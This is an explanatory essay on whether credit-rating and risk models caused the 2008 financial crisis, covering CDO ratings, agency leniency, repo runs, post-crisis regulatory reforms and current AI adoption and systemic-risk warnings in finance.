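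When there are few crises to test against, useless indicators can also look good by chance. An indicator that gives warnings at random in three years out of twenty has a 15% chance of giving one in the year before any particular crisis. Among 244 such indicators, about 37 would "predict" one crisis, five or six would predict two, and almost certainly none would predict ten. Fouliard and colleagues checked for this error by giving their method invented crisis dates, which it failed to predict. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out that hindsight influenced the choice of indicators.

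Researchers who know that the crisis began with housing and debt will test housing and debt as predictors. Fouliard and colleagues reply that economists had written about most of their variables by 1978, and some by 1933, though they admit that a few of the exact measures did not exist in the past. Greenwood and colleagues repeated their analysis with data ending in 2000. The results for businesses hardly changed, and those for households became stronger. The results were somewhat weaker when the cut-offs also came from the earlier data. These checks are useful, but Greenwood and colleagues still designed the red-zone rule after the crisis.

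Even with hindsight, researchers disagree about the best warning signs. House prices are central to the household red zone, but Bluwstein and colleagues found that house prices added little to their models. Credit growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates mattered most. Researchers also disagree about which events count as crises. One widely used list includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that the list used by Greenwood and colleagues leaves out, so a warning before either date would be counted as a false alarm only on the second list.

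The best evidence that the pattern is more than hindsight is a study that Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe published before the crisis, in 2002, the year the United States entered the household red zone. They found that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had predicted banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. Greenwood and colleagues cite this work.

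## Did the models cause the crisis, or did people misuse them?

The models caused the crisis only if better ones would have made it materially smaller, with fewer bad loans, less borrowing by banks or a milder panic. People must also have been able to build those better models at the time and willing to act on them. If a bank would have bought the same bonds whatever its model predicted, the model's errors didn't affect the purchase.

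Three other explanations compete with this one. People may have distorted the ratings for money, nearly everyone may have been too optimistic about housing, or banks may have relied so heavily on short-term borrowing that modest losses could start a run.

### Would investors have bought the bonds without AAA ratings?

Many investment managers could not ignore credit ratings. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) cites a survey in which 74% of the American managers and 78% of the European ones had to observe a minimum rating. Banks also had an incentive to buy highly rated bonds, because they could hold much less capital against them.

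This shows that the ratings mattered, but an agency could have given the same ratings without a model. A better test is what happened to "CDO-squareds", which pooled tranches of CDOs that held company debt. To rate one, an agency's CDO group merged all the underlying company debts into a single pool and modelled that pool. For mortgage CDOs, the agency's mortgage group rated each bond first, and the CDO group took those ratings as given.

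The two-step method counted the benefits of diversification twice, once in each bond's rating and again in the CDO's. The stricter method for CDO-squareds made repackaging less profitable, and the CDO-squared market stayed far smaller than the market for mortgage CDOs.

The same agencies earned fees from both products, so fees alone can't easily explain the difference. The comparison suggests that the choice of method affected how many CDOs banks built, but this evidence is limited because the supply of mortgage bonds was also growing quickly.

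Rating agencies could also have developed a better method for mortgage CDOs. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency modelled the mortgages underlying a set of BBB bonds out of curiosity. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between the bonds, while Standard & Poor's and Moody's assumed about 0.3. The specialists were not responsible for mortgage CDOs and knew their method was crude, so they never wrote it up.

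One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage bonds unprofitable to build. This is because the AAA layer's risk rises steeply with correlation. By the copula formula, the AAA layer of the typical CDO described earlier has a risk of loss of about 1 in 10,000 at a correlation of 0.3, 1 in 500 at 0.5, and 1 in 90 at 0.8. The specialists could have found the problem without a larger data set if they had modeled the risk down to the mortgages.

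### How the ratings changed the lending behind them

Unlike a weather forecast, a financial model can change what it describes. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title term for cases where using a model undermines its assumptions.

MacKenzie argues that something like this happened to mortgages. The rating models made BBB bonds valuable as raw material for CDOs, whose managers drove out the specialised investors. Those investors typically had a week to study a deal, and could stop bad lending by refusing to buy. By 2005 and 2006, the time to study a deal was often less than a day. One interviewee recalled CDO builders who complained about the quality of the bonds but bought them anyway, because they earned no fees until the CDO was complete. Even lenders with poor reputations could now sell their riskiest tranches. The default records behind the ratings came largely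 from the earlier period, when specialised investors were still checking the deals.

Demand from CDOs eventually exceeded the supply of BBB bonds. Banks then built "synthetic" CDOs, which sold insurance on mortgage bonds instead of buying the bonds. The buyers of that insurance were often traders who expected the bonds to fail. Their purchases at first helped banks create more CDOs, but also multiplied the bets on each bond. If a $10 million tranche fails after CDOs have sold $40 million of insurance on it, the bond's owner loses $10 million and the CDOs lose another $40 million. The insurance buyers gain that $40 million, but the losses can still ruin a bank.

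MacKenzie calls the claim that CDOs weakened lending standards "a hypothesis, albeit a plausible one". CDOs dominated the market for BBB tranches, but other investors also bought the much larger AAA tranches and so helped fund the same loans. Rajan and colleagues found that lenders came to ignore information they did not have to report. This fits MacKenzie's account, but it fits an explanation based on incentives equally well, because lenders who sell their loans have less reason to be careful whether or not anyone builds CDOs.

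### Did the rating agencies override their models?

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the top agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that received that rating. In a 2009 draft covering CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they reported that 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's AAA share were upward. On average, the adjustments added 12.1 percentage points to that share, or $121 million in a $1 billion CDO.

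The weakest CDOs gained the most, as a comparison of the top and bottom fifths shows.

| CDOs, ranked by the model's AAA share | AAA share according to the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | almost none | 85.3% |

Neither the CDO manager's experience nor extra protection such as insurance explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, so the analysts' judgment did not improve the ratings. The agency also applied its own standards leniently. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met its published limit on default risk for that rating, and most of the others met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, it would have rated the AAA tranches BBB on average.

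This is strong evidence that the models were not solely to blame for the ratings. They could still have contributed, because a model that assumed a low correlation between mortgage bonds would have produced large AAA layers even without adjustment. The adjustments alone also don't show why analysts made them. Analysts may have been working backwards from the AAA share that bankers wanted, or they may have honestly distrusted the model's harsher results.

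*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, another study of CDO ratings, gives more direct evidence of a motive. It found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. A competitor's leniency doesn't make a CDO safer, so the agencies were more likely competing for business.

Internal emails, many of them obtained by the Senate investigation that produced *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, show the same pressure. In 2004, employees of Standard & Poor's discussed losing a large mortgage deal to Moody's because they had asked for at least 10% more protection. In 2006, a UBS banker warned the agency that stricter rules for second loans would "kill" its home-loan business. In 2005, Frank Parisi, a research director at the agency, wrote that it could have released LEVELS 6.0, the unused version of its mortgage model, months earlier if it had not needed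 to "massage" its figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect its market share.

Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 shows how this pressure could affect a rating. In spring 2007, analysts at Standard & Poor's complained that UBS was not cooperating with their requests, and a senior director wrote that such deals were "likely not to perform". The CDO then failed the agency's cash-flow test by one hundredth of a percentage point. An analyst reported that a colleague had tried many ways to make it pass. A day later the analysts found a mistake in the model, and the CDO passed once they corrected it. The mistake may have been real, but they were evidently looking only for mistakes that would help the deal. The top three tranches received AAA ratings on 10 April 2007. By January 2010, all nine tranches had fallen to D, the grade for default.

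William Black, a professor of economics and law, accuses the industry's modellers more broadly. In *How the “Super Crunchers” Became the “Super Torturers” of Finance Data*, Black (2015) criticises *Super Crunchers*, a 2007 book by the Yale law professor Ian Ayres that favoured decisions based on very large data sets over human judgement. Black argues that people in finance tortured their data. The website Naked Capitalism's introduction to his essay calls this the "deliberate abuse of models" and distinguishes it from naive modelling. This charge differs from Cukier's because people who torture data to get an answer don't necessarily trust it. The work on Vertical comes close to what Black describes, but it doesn't show that most modellers behaved this way.

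The Senate's staff chose the most striking emails from a huge collection, so the emails can't show how common such behaviour was. Griffin and Tang remarked in 2009, before the Senate's report, that the Securities and Exchange Commission had searched more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. The statistical studies are better evidence of how far the leniency went, at least for CDOs.

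MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies had seen the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it to earn fees. The low correlation they assumed looked cautious at the time. One researcher measured how closely the losses of different mortgage pools had moved together between 1995 and 2002, and found an average correlation of only 0.06. An agency that relied only on that data would have given mortgage CDOs even larger AAA layers. But MacKenzie's interviewees at the agencies were mostly CDO specialists, so he had little evidence about the people who rated the underlying mortgage bonds.

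The loosening of rating standards seems too small to explain the whole error on BBB subprime bonds. MacKenzie cites a study that adjusted for loan quality and found that the share of a typical subprime deal rated below AAA fell from roughly 24% to 19% between mid-2005 and mid-2007. Standard & Poor's CDO model assumed that about 0.5% of BBB mortgage bonds would default within three years, whereas 56% of the BBB subprime bonds issued between 2005 and 2007 had defaulted by July 2009. Under the older, stricter standards, most of those bonds would probably still have been in serious trouble.

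### Did people in the industry believe in the boom?

If bankers knew the bonds were bad, they should have been careful with their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at the homes that mid-level managers in the mortgage-bond business bought and sold. They compared about 400 of these managers with similar numbers of stock analysts and of lawyers who did not specialise in property. During 2004–2006, managers who expected a crash should have sold their homes, moved somewhere cheaper or at least avoided buying more property.

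On average, the managers did none of these things. According to a passage from the study that the economist Kling quotes in *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, they increased their exposure to housing by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. Differences in interest rates did not explain this, and their homes performed significantly worse as investments. A 2012 draft by Cheng and colleagues found that real-estate lawyers did better than the managers, so some people close to the market apparently understood the risk.

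The test has a weakness, because people also buy homes to live in. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy" and pointed to a mansion belonging to the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund known for its bets against mortgage CDOs. A rich investor who expects a crash may buy a house anyway and bet against the market elsewhere, but this objection applies better to a few hedge-fund managers than to hundreds of mid-level employees, who had less money to spare. The study is good evidence that most of these employees did not expect a crash, but it can't show whether they believed in the models or just in rising house prices. Foote and colleagues also rejected the story that insiders had deceived uninformed borrowers and investors.

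The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer explain how so many people could become too optimistic at once. In *A Crisis of Beliefs* (2018), they argue that people overreact to recent news. If *r*₀ is the forecast that older data justified and *r* is the forecast that current data justifies, people actually expect

*r* + *θ*(*r* − *r*₀)

where *θ* measures how strongly they overreact. A *θ* of zero means that they use the data correctly. Suppose *θ* is 1 and the justified forecast for house-price growth rises from 2% to 5% a year. People then expect 5 + (5 − 2) = 8%. If the justified forecast later slips to 4%, they expect only 4 + (4 − 5) = 3%. The evidence has changed by one point, but their beliefs have dropped by five.

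This could explain why investors neglected the risk of a crash during the boom and then panicked. Gennaioli and Shleifer support the theory with surveys in which forecasters make predictable errors, expecting too much after good news and too little after bad. If they are right, a better formula would have helped only a little, because optimistic people would have used optimistic inputs. Lehman's analysts put the chance of a crash in house prices at only 5%, although their forecast of the resulting losses was fairly good.

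But optimism about housing can't explain one of the largest trading losses of the crisis, the loss of about $9 billion by a group of traders at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. In late 2006 and early 2007, the group expected many BBB mortgage bonds to fail and had bought $2 billion of insurance on them. According to MacKenzie, the group sold insurance on at least $16 billion of AAA tranches of CDOs to pay the premiums. Those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB bonds. If the bonds failed together, as the traders should have feared, the AAA tranches would fail too.

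These traders were pessimistic about the mortgages but still trusted the CDO ratings. They may have believed that the bonds' defaults would be weakly correlated, but MacKenzie thinks it more likely that they simply assumed anything rated AAA was much safer than anything rated BBB. Other banks seem to have shared that view. Merrill Lynch could have insured $2 billion of its own top CDO tranches with the group but refused because the price was $800,000 a year more than it wanted to pay. A bank that thought the tranches were seriously at risk would surely have paid the difference. The episode is strong evidence that the ratings misled people independently of any general optimism, although it concerns only a few trading desks.

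### Why did small losses on AAA mortgage bonds lead to a panic?

AAA ratings proved much more reliable for ordinary mortgage bonds than for CDOs. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA bonds without backing from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the government had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013. For AAA bonds backed by subprime loans, the loss was 0.42%, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). For the whole market, including the lower grades, NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* reports losses of less than $350 billion, about 6.5% of the bonds' value before the crisis.

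Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the agencies' errors on AAA mortgage bonds were modest, which challenges the view that bad mortgage ratings were a major factor in the crisis. Their result is consistent with the earlier count, in which almost 10% of Moody's top-rated mortgage bonds from 2006 failed to repay all their principal, because the shortfall on a bond can be small. Older deals don't explain the low subprime figure, since later AAA subprime bonds did no worse. Very low interest rates and government rescues after 2008 probably reduced the losses, but the AAA layers had also been built to survive a very large number of defaults.

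The CDOs had no such margin because they held the layers meant to absorb those defaults. MacKenzie reports that over 80% of the mortgage CDOs issued in 2007 had an "event of default", which usually meant that their assets were no longer worth enough to cover the AAA tranches. When Morgan Stanley sold back part of its position in such tranches, it recovered only 7% of their face value. The large financial firms in one study he cites wrote down about two and a half times as much on CDOs as on mortgage bonds. Ospina and Uhlig's finding therefore weakens the case against the agencies' AAA ratings of mortgage bonds, but not against their CDO ratings.

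Another question is why prices fell so far. By early 2008, the market indices of subprime bonds implied very large losses even on highly rated tranches. Gary Gorton, who had designed AIG's default model, argues that the main event was a bank run in a market most people had never heard of. Banks bought many of their bonds with "repo" loans, which often lasted only overnight, and gave the lender the bonds as security. The haircut is the difference between the value of the bonds and the size of the loan.

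Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of bonds and pays for $98 billion of them with repo loans, so the haircut is 2%. If lenders become nervous and demand a haircut of 20%, they will lend only $80 billion, and the bank must immediately find another $18 billion. If it sells bonds to raise the money, their prices fall, which makes lenders more nervous. The bank can fail this way even if every bond would eventually have paid in full.

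In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), Gorton and Andrew Metrick tracked the haircuts on a range of securitised bonds. The average rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Lenders knew that somebody had large subprime losses but not who, so they lent less against many kinds of bonds. Gorton compares this to a food scare in which shoppers avoid all beef because they can't tell which packets are contaminated.

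Gorton had a personal reason to blame a panic, because it would make his model for AIG look better. The size of the run he describes is also in doubt. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov found in *Sizing Up Repo* (2014) that repo loans from money market funds and similar lenders against private securitised bonds had almost disappeared, but that the drop was only $182 billion. There was a larger run on the short-term debt of "conduits", companies that banks had set up to hold long-term bonds. MacKenzie notes that banks had agreed to lend to their conduits if other funding was unavailable, so the conduits' losses fell on the banks. The evidence for a run is therefore very good, even if Gorton and Metrick focused on the smaller part of it.

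The ratings may have started the run. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* calls the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 the immediate trigger of the crisis, perhaps more than any other single event. If the agencies had given lower ratings from the start, they would have had fewer to cut, and lenders would have had less reason for shock. But house prices were already falling, more borrowers were missing mortgage payments, and two Bear Stearns hedge funds had run into trouble before the downgrades, so lenders might have become nervous a few weeks later anyway.

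### What the official inquiry and a panel of economists concluded

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could not agree on the causes. Its six Democratic appointees concluded in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable. They blamed failures of regulation, excessive borrowing, poor risk management and a breakdown in ethics. They also wrote that financial firms and rating agencies had let mathematical models replace judgement too often, and that "risk management became risk justification". They made their strongest claim about the rating agencies, stating that the crisis could not have happened without them. That claim needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but the majority based it mainly on how much investors depended on ratings.

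Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, dissented. They listed ten essential causes, including bad ratings, but began with a worldwide credit bubble. They pointed out that several European countries with different regulations had housing bubbles too. This seriously weakens any claim that American rating models caused the boom. Spain and Ireland had enormous booms with little American-style subprime lending, so cheap credit and optimism could evidently produce one without those models. The European comparison is less relevant to the CDO losses, which came mostly from American mortgages.

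The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy for encouraging 27 million subprime and other risky loans, about half of all mortgages. If Wallison was right, better rating models would have reduced lending much less, because government policy created much of the demand for such loans. The majority examined this argument and found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

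In October 2017, the University of Chicago's business school asked panels of leading American and European economists to rate the importance of twelve possible causes of the crisis. They ranked flawed regulation and supervision first. The underestimation of risks from financial engineering came second, mortgage fraud and bad incentives third, runs on short-term funding fourth, and the failures of rating agencies fifth. The survey records informed opinion but doesn't test whether it is right. The second answer is also ambiguous, because banks could have underestimated the risks through bad models, optimism or a lack of interest in finding out.

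### Were the models an accessory?

The mortgage models made it easier for lenders and bankers to sell loans they already wanted to sell. The CDO models arguably played a larger role, because without the low correlations they used, banks could not have turned most of a pool of BBB bonds into AAA tranches.

The losses show roughly how much this mattered. MacKenzie cites an October 2008 estimate by the International Monetary Fund that the crisis would cost $1.4 trillion, of which $290 billion, about a fifth, would come from CDOs of mortgage and similar bonds. Banks bore at least half of that $290 billion, and insurers another 20–25%. These CDOs accounted for a much larger share of the losses at some firms, including about half at AIG and 62% at Citigroup. If the agencies had used a correlation high enough to stop banks from building these CDOs, and nothing else had changed, Citigroup would have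 lost about $21 billion instead of $55 billion.

The benefit of better CDO models would have been smaller if banks had found another way to take the same risks, and larger if lenders had been unable to sell their worst loans. Some failures would probably have happened anyway. CDOs played only a small part in the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, and the British bank HBOS got into trouble mainly through reckless lending, particularly on commercial property. Better models would probably have made the crisis significantly smaller, especially at the largest banks, but they would not have prevented the housing bust or removed the danger of a run.

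Incentives also limited what a better model could have achieved. Fitch assumed a correlation of about 0.55 between subprime bonds, well above the figures Standard & Poor's and Moody's used. Its share of CDO ratings fell from around 65% before 2004 to about 15% in 2006–2007. MacKenzie warns that Fitch's model worked differently, so its higher correlation may not have produced stricter ratings, and that Fitch may have lost business for other reasons. But bankers could choose which agencies rated their deals, and Standard & Poor's had already lost at least one large deal by asking for more protection. An agency that adopted a much stricter CDO model on its own would probably have lost most of its CDO business to competitors, and banks would have kept building the same CDOs.

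## How have banks and regulators tried to guard against overconfident models?

Regulators can set a standard for every bank at once, so no bank loses business by being the only strict one. Since 2009 they have changed how banks must check their models, measure extreme losses and prepare for a housing bust, though no comparable bust has yet tested most of these changes.

### Giving someone the power to object

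Two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It covers model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Even a sound model can give wrong results if a bank applies it to a new product. Standard & Poor's had made a similar mistake when it gave pairs of mortgage bonds the same correlation as pairs of companies.

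The regulators mainly demanded "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. They thought critics needed incentives, competence and influence. At UBS, the research analysts who doubted the subprime models had the competence but apparently not the influence. The British bankers who ran mild stress tests to protect their bonuses had no incentive to object.

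The regulators also warned that people seldom question a model whose results benefit them. They told banks to test models with extreme inputs and to check whether the data resembled their own business, especially for new products. They recommended reporting a range of estimates to avoid "spurious precision".

An early test of the guidance at JPMorgan went badly. In January 2012 the bank's investment office adopted a new model that cut its reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The bank later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made prices look half as volatile as they were. The office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that year. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, describes how the office pressed the bank's reviewers to approve the model quickly. Despite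 their formal authority, the reviewers had too little influence. This one failure doesn't show that such reviews are useless, since reviewers may have prevented other losses by rejecting bad models.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge but aimed the guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They said they would not criticise a bank merely for failing to comply, although they could still act against unsafe practices. The new passage on testing recommends trying a model on a different period from the one used to build it but, unlike SR 11-7, does not mention extreme inputs.

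The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both were changing so quickly. According to KPMG, they planned to ask for information about such models. In November the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess them. The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a system could do, so a basic program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced one that only drafts documents (OCC, 2026). But it sets no new expectations for banks, as Newsroom America reported.

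The lighter approach may let reviewers concentrate on the most important models. But it gives them less support when a profitable department wants a model approved, which was the problem at JPMorgan.

### Counting the losses beyond the cut-off

In 2009, the Basel Committee added "stressed" value at risk to its rules for assets that banks trade, because data from the calm years before the crisis had been misleading. A bank must repeat its calculation using data from a year of heavy losses, such as 2008, and hold capital against both results.

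This works only if a suitable bad year exists. Before 2007, mortgage CDOs had never had one.

In 2016 the committee decided to replace value at risk in these rules with expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Unlike value at risk, expected shortfall counts the losses beyond the cut-off. The two measures give very different results for the earlier example of a $50 billion CDO holding with a 0.5% chance of losing half its value.

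| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Value at risk at 99% | zero |
| Expected shortfall at 97.5% | $5 billion |

The worst 2.5% of cases include the 0.5% in which the bank loses $25 billion and another 2% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss across them is 0.5 × 25 ÷ 2.5 = $5 billion. If losses followed the bell curve, the two measures would be almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change therefore matters mostly for assets with heavy tails.

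Expected shortfall still depends on the modeller's estimate of how likely the disaster is. A modeller who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 200 would calculate an expected shortfall of only $100 million. The committee went further for securitised bonds held for trading and barred banks from using their own models to set capital for them. Banks and regulators have little experience of the new rules so far, because the European Union and Britain postponed their versions to 2027 or later.

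### Making banks assume a housing bust

Lehman's analysts misjudged how likely a housing bust was. A supervisor can avoid having to make that judgment by requiring every bank to show that it could survive a bust.

In spring 2009, American regulators stress-tested the 19 largest bank holding companies. In their harsher scenario, house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and another 7% in 2010. Prices fell from the start, unlike in OFHEO's old scenario for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulators projected losses of about $600 billion and told ten of the companies to raise a total of $75 billion in capital.

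In *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied how share prices reacted to the test. Investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but the size of the shortfalls surprised them, so they did learn something new from the test. It is harder to say how much the test helped to end the panic, because the government had also promised capital to banks that could not raise it privately.

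Later tests have assumed severe falls in house prices. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 scenario, house prices fell by 33% and unemployment reached 10%, and all 22 banks stayed above their minimum capital. But banks can fail for other reasons. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It was not yet subject to the test, and the test might not have helped, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios at the time assumed very low interest rates.

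In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenario. OFHEO's experience is a reason for caution, because its duty to publish slowed every change. But publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Frame and colleagues could reconstruct OFHEO's test only because the agency had described it in detail.

### An oath for modellers and a rule for dogs

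Two well-known modellers, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, appealed directly to their colleagues in *The Financial Modelers' Manifesto*, published in January 2009. Derman is a former physicist who had worked at Goldman Sachs, and Wilmott is a mathematician who trains people in the field. They argued that equations will never describe markets as reliably as they describe physical objects, because markets depend on people. The manifesto ends with an oath that includes the line "I didn't make the world, and it doesn't satisfy my equations". Modellers who take it promise to state their assumptions and not to give users false comfort about a model's accuracy.

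The advice is sensible, but it assumes that the modellers were the overconfident ones. Most of those who gave MacKenzie and Spears an opinion of the Gaussian copula before the crisis disliked it. Their banks kept using it because of accounting and bonuses, which an oath would not have changed.

Haldane wanted to change the rules instead. In *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with his Bank of England colleague Vasileios Madouros, he pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, just by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. He argued that simple rules can also work better than complex ones in finance when data on extreme events is scarce, because a complex rule has many parameters to estimate and will fit some of them to chance patterns.

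One of his examples was how to divide money among investments. To calculate the best mix of 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. Dividing the money equally requires no estimates. Research by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal suggested that an investor would need about 250 years of monthly data for the calculated mix to reliably outperform equal division.

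Bank regulators face a similar choice between complex and simple rules. The complex rule compares a bank's capital with its assets after multiplying each asset by a risk weight. The simple rule, the leverage ratio, compares capital with total assets. The table shows the capital each rule requires for $1 billion of AAA bonds and for $1 billion of company loans. The calculations use typical risk weights of 20% for the bonds and 100% for the loans, a requirement of 8% of weighted assets, and the 3% minimum leverage ratio that the Basel Committee later adopted.

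| Asset | Risk-weighted rule | Leverage rule |
|---|---|---|
| AAA mortgage bonds | $16 million | $30 million |
| Company loans | $80 million | $30 million |

A wrong AAA rating makes the capital requirement wrong under the risk-weighted rule but has no effect under the leverage rule, which doesn't use ratings. Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 and found that the leverage ratio helped to identify those that later failed or needed rescue, while the risk-weighted ratio did not. However, all of these banks went through the same crisis, so the effective sample size is well below 100.

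However, banks can game a simple rule. A bank bound only by the leverage rule needs $30 million of capital for either asset in the table, so it has a reason to choose the riskier, higher-paying one. Banks can also disguise their total assets. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner of Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the firm had temporarily moved about $50 billion off its books at the end of a quarter in 2008, cutting its reported net leverage from 13.9 to 12.1.

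Banks can also game complex rules, as CDO builders gamed the rating models. Regulators now apply both risk-weighted capital requirements and a leverage ratio requirement, which makes either harder to evade. In *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-taking and Bank Stability* (2017), Michael Grill, Jan Hannes Lang and Jonathan Smith found that European banks with low leverage ratios took slightly more risk once they expected the leverage ratio requirement, but that their extra capital more than offset this risk.

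### How far financial firms rely on AI

Many financial firms now use machine learning for decisions that older statistical models once supported. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the most common risk and compliance uses were fraud detection, at 58%, and credit risk modelling, at 54%. Both figures include pilot projects, and most AI use was still in back-office work.

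The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, survey the UK financial industry's use of AI every two years. Their *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that the share reached 86% in 2026.

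Few firms let AI act alone. A Chinese news report on the 2026 survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them much autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year.

In a survey of UK financial firms, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important (see also Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms claimed to understand such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and because they assessed themselves, the real level of understanding could be lower. Investors who relied on ratings before 2007 similarly trusted a judgement they could not check.

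In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, proposed a menu of 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, from which firms could choose. It published the final version in October, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026). It is too early to know whether the practices change anything.

### Danielsson and Uthemann's warning

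Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada doubt that AI can learn much about crises. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), they noted that the financial system generates many petabytes of data a day, but a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. A century of such a country's records would contain two or three crises. In *AI and financial stability* (2025), a talk at an event of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Danielsson added that the data comes from the centre of the distribution and hardly ever from the tails.

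The details of each crisis are also new, according to Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), although every crisis involves excessive borrowing, a rush to safety and mistrust of others. Supervisors therefore tend to learn which data they needed only after a crisis has begun. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of 2008, when nobody had collected the necessary data and the law prevented supervisors from combining much of what did exist.

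They went too far in calling the main danger of 2008 "practically impossible to discover before" it struck. Several investors found the weak mortgage bonds, and simple measures of debt and house prices already pointed to trouble. Their argument is stronger on who would bear the losses, which even the authorities could not work out.

Success in ordinary times may make the problem worse. Danielsson (2026) argues in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that people trust AI more as it performs well day to day, although it is least reliable in a crisis. Stable ratings had made the CDO manager Wing Chau complacent in much the same way.

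The warning also covers firms using similar models. Suppose 20 banks each have a separate model with a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless dip in prices for the start of a crisis. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least ten banks sell by mistake is about 1 in 90 million. If all 20 use the same model, the chance is 5%. Their selling then pushes prices down, which can start a real crisis.

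Danielsson expects most firms to depend on a few AI companies and data suppliers. He thinks an AI that manages a bank's cash might calm the market in a mild shock by buying while prices are low, but in a severe shock it would try to sell before everyone else, and much faster than people could.

His precedent is August 2007, when funds with similar strategies sold together. Goldman's GEO fund had its "25-standard deviation" days that same month. The episode shows that similar strategies can lead funds to sell together even without modern AI. Banks had already used the same model, the Gaussian copula, for years. Because so few firms let AI trade on its own, the claim that AI will make such episodes worse is still a forecast.

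### What AI could do for supervisors

Danielsson and Uthemann also see benefits in AI. They expect it to do routine supervision well, because that work has plenty of data and fairly stable rules, and mistakes in it do little harm. AI is also helping to reconcile the inconsistent records that kept banks like UBS from adding up their own risks. Supervisors now depend largely on written reports and inspections. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) suggest connecting supervisors' AI directly to banks' AI. A supervisor could then ask how each bank would respond to a shock, feed the answers back to the others, and see within minutes whether their reactions would spread the damage.

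AI could also examine many more scenarios than a committee can. A program can search for events that would ruin a particular bank, without estimating how likely they are, rather than draw more scenarios from a model of calm years. Such a search could have revealed the danger of collateral demands at AIG even though no past crisis had included them. A bank could also use this kind of search to find a portfolio that passes a stress test but is just as risky, which Danielsson considers a serious danger.

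A supervisor that uses the same AI as the banks may miss the same risks, and then mistake its agreement with the banks for confirmation. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend using several AI systems from different suppliers, trained on different data. This would help only if the systems' errors were independent, but Danielsson notes that even rival AI models learn from much the same data.
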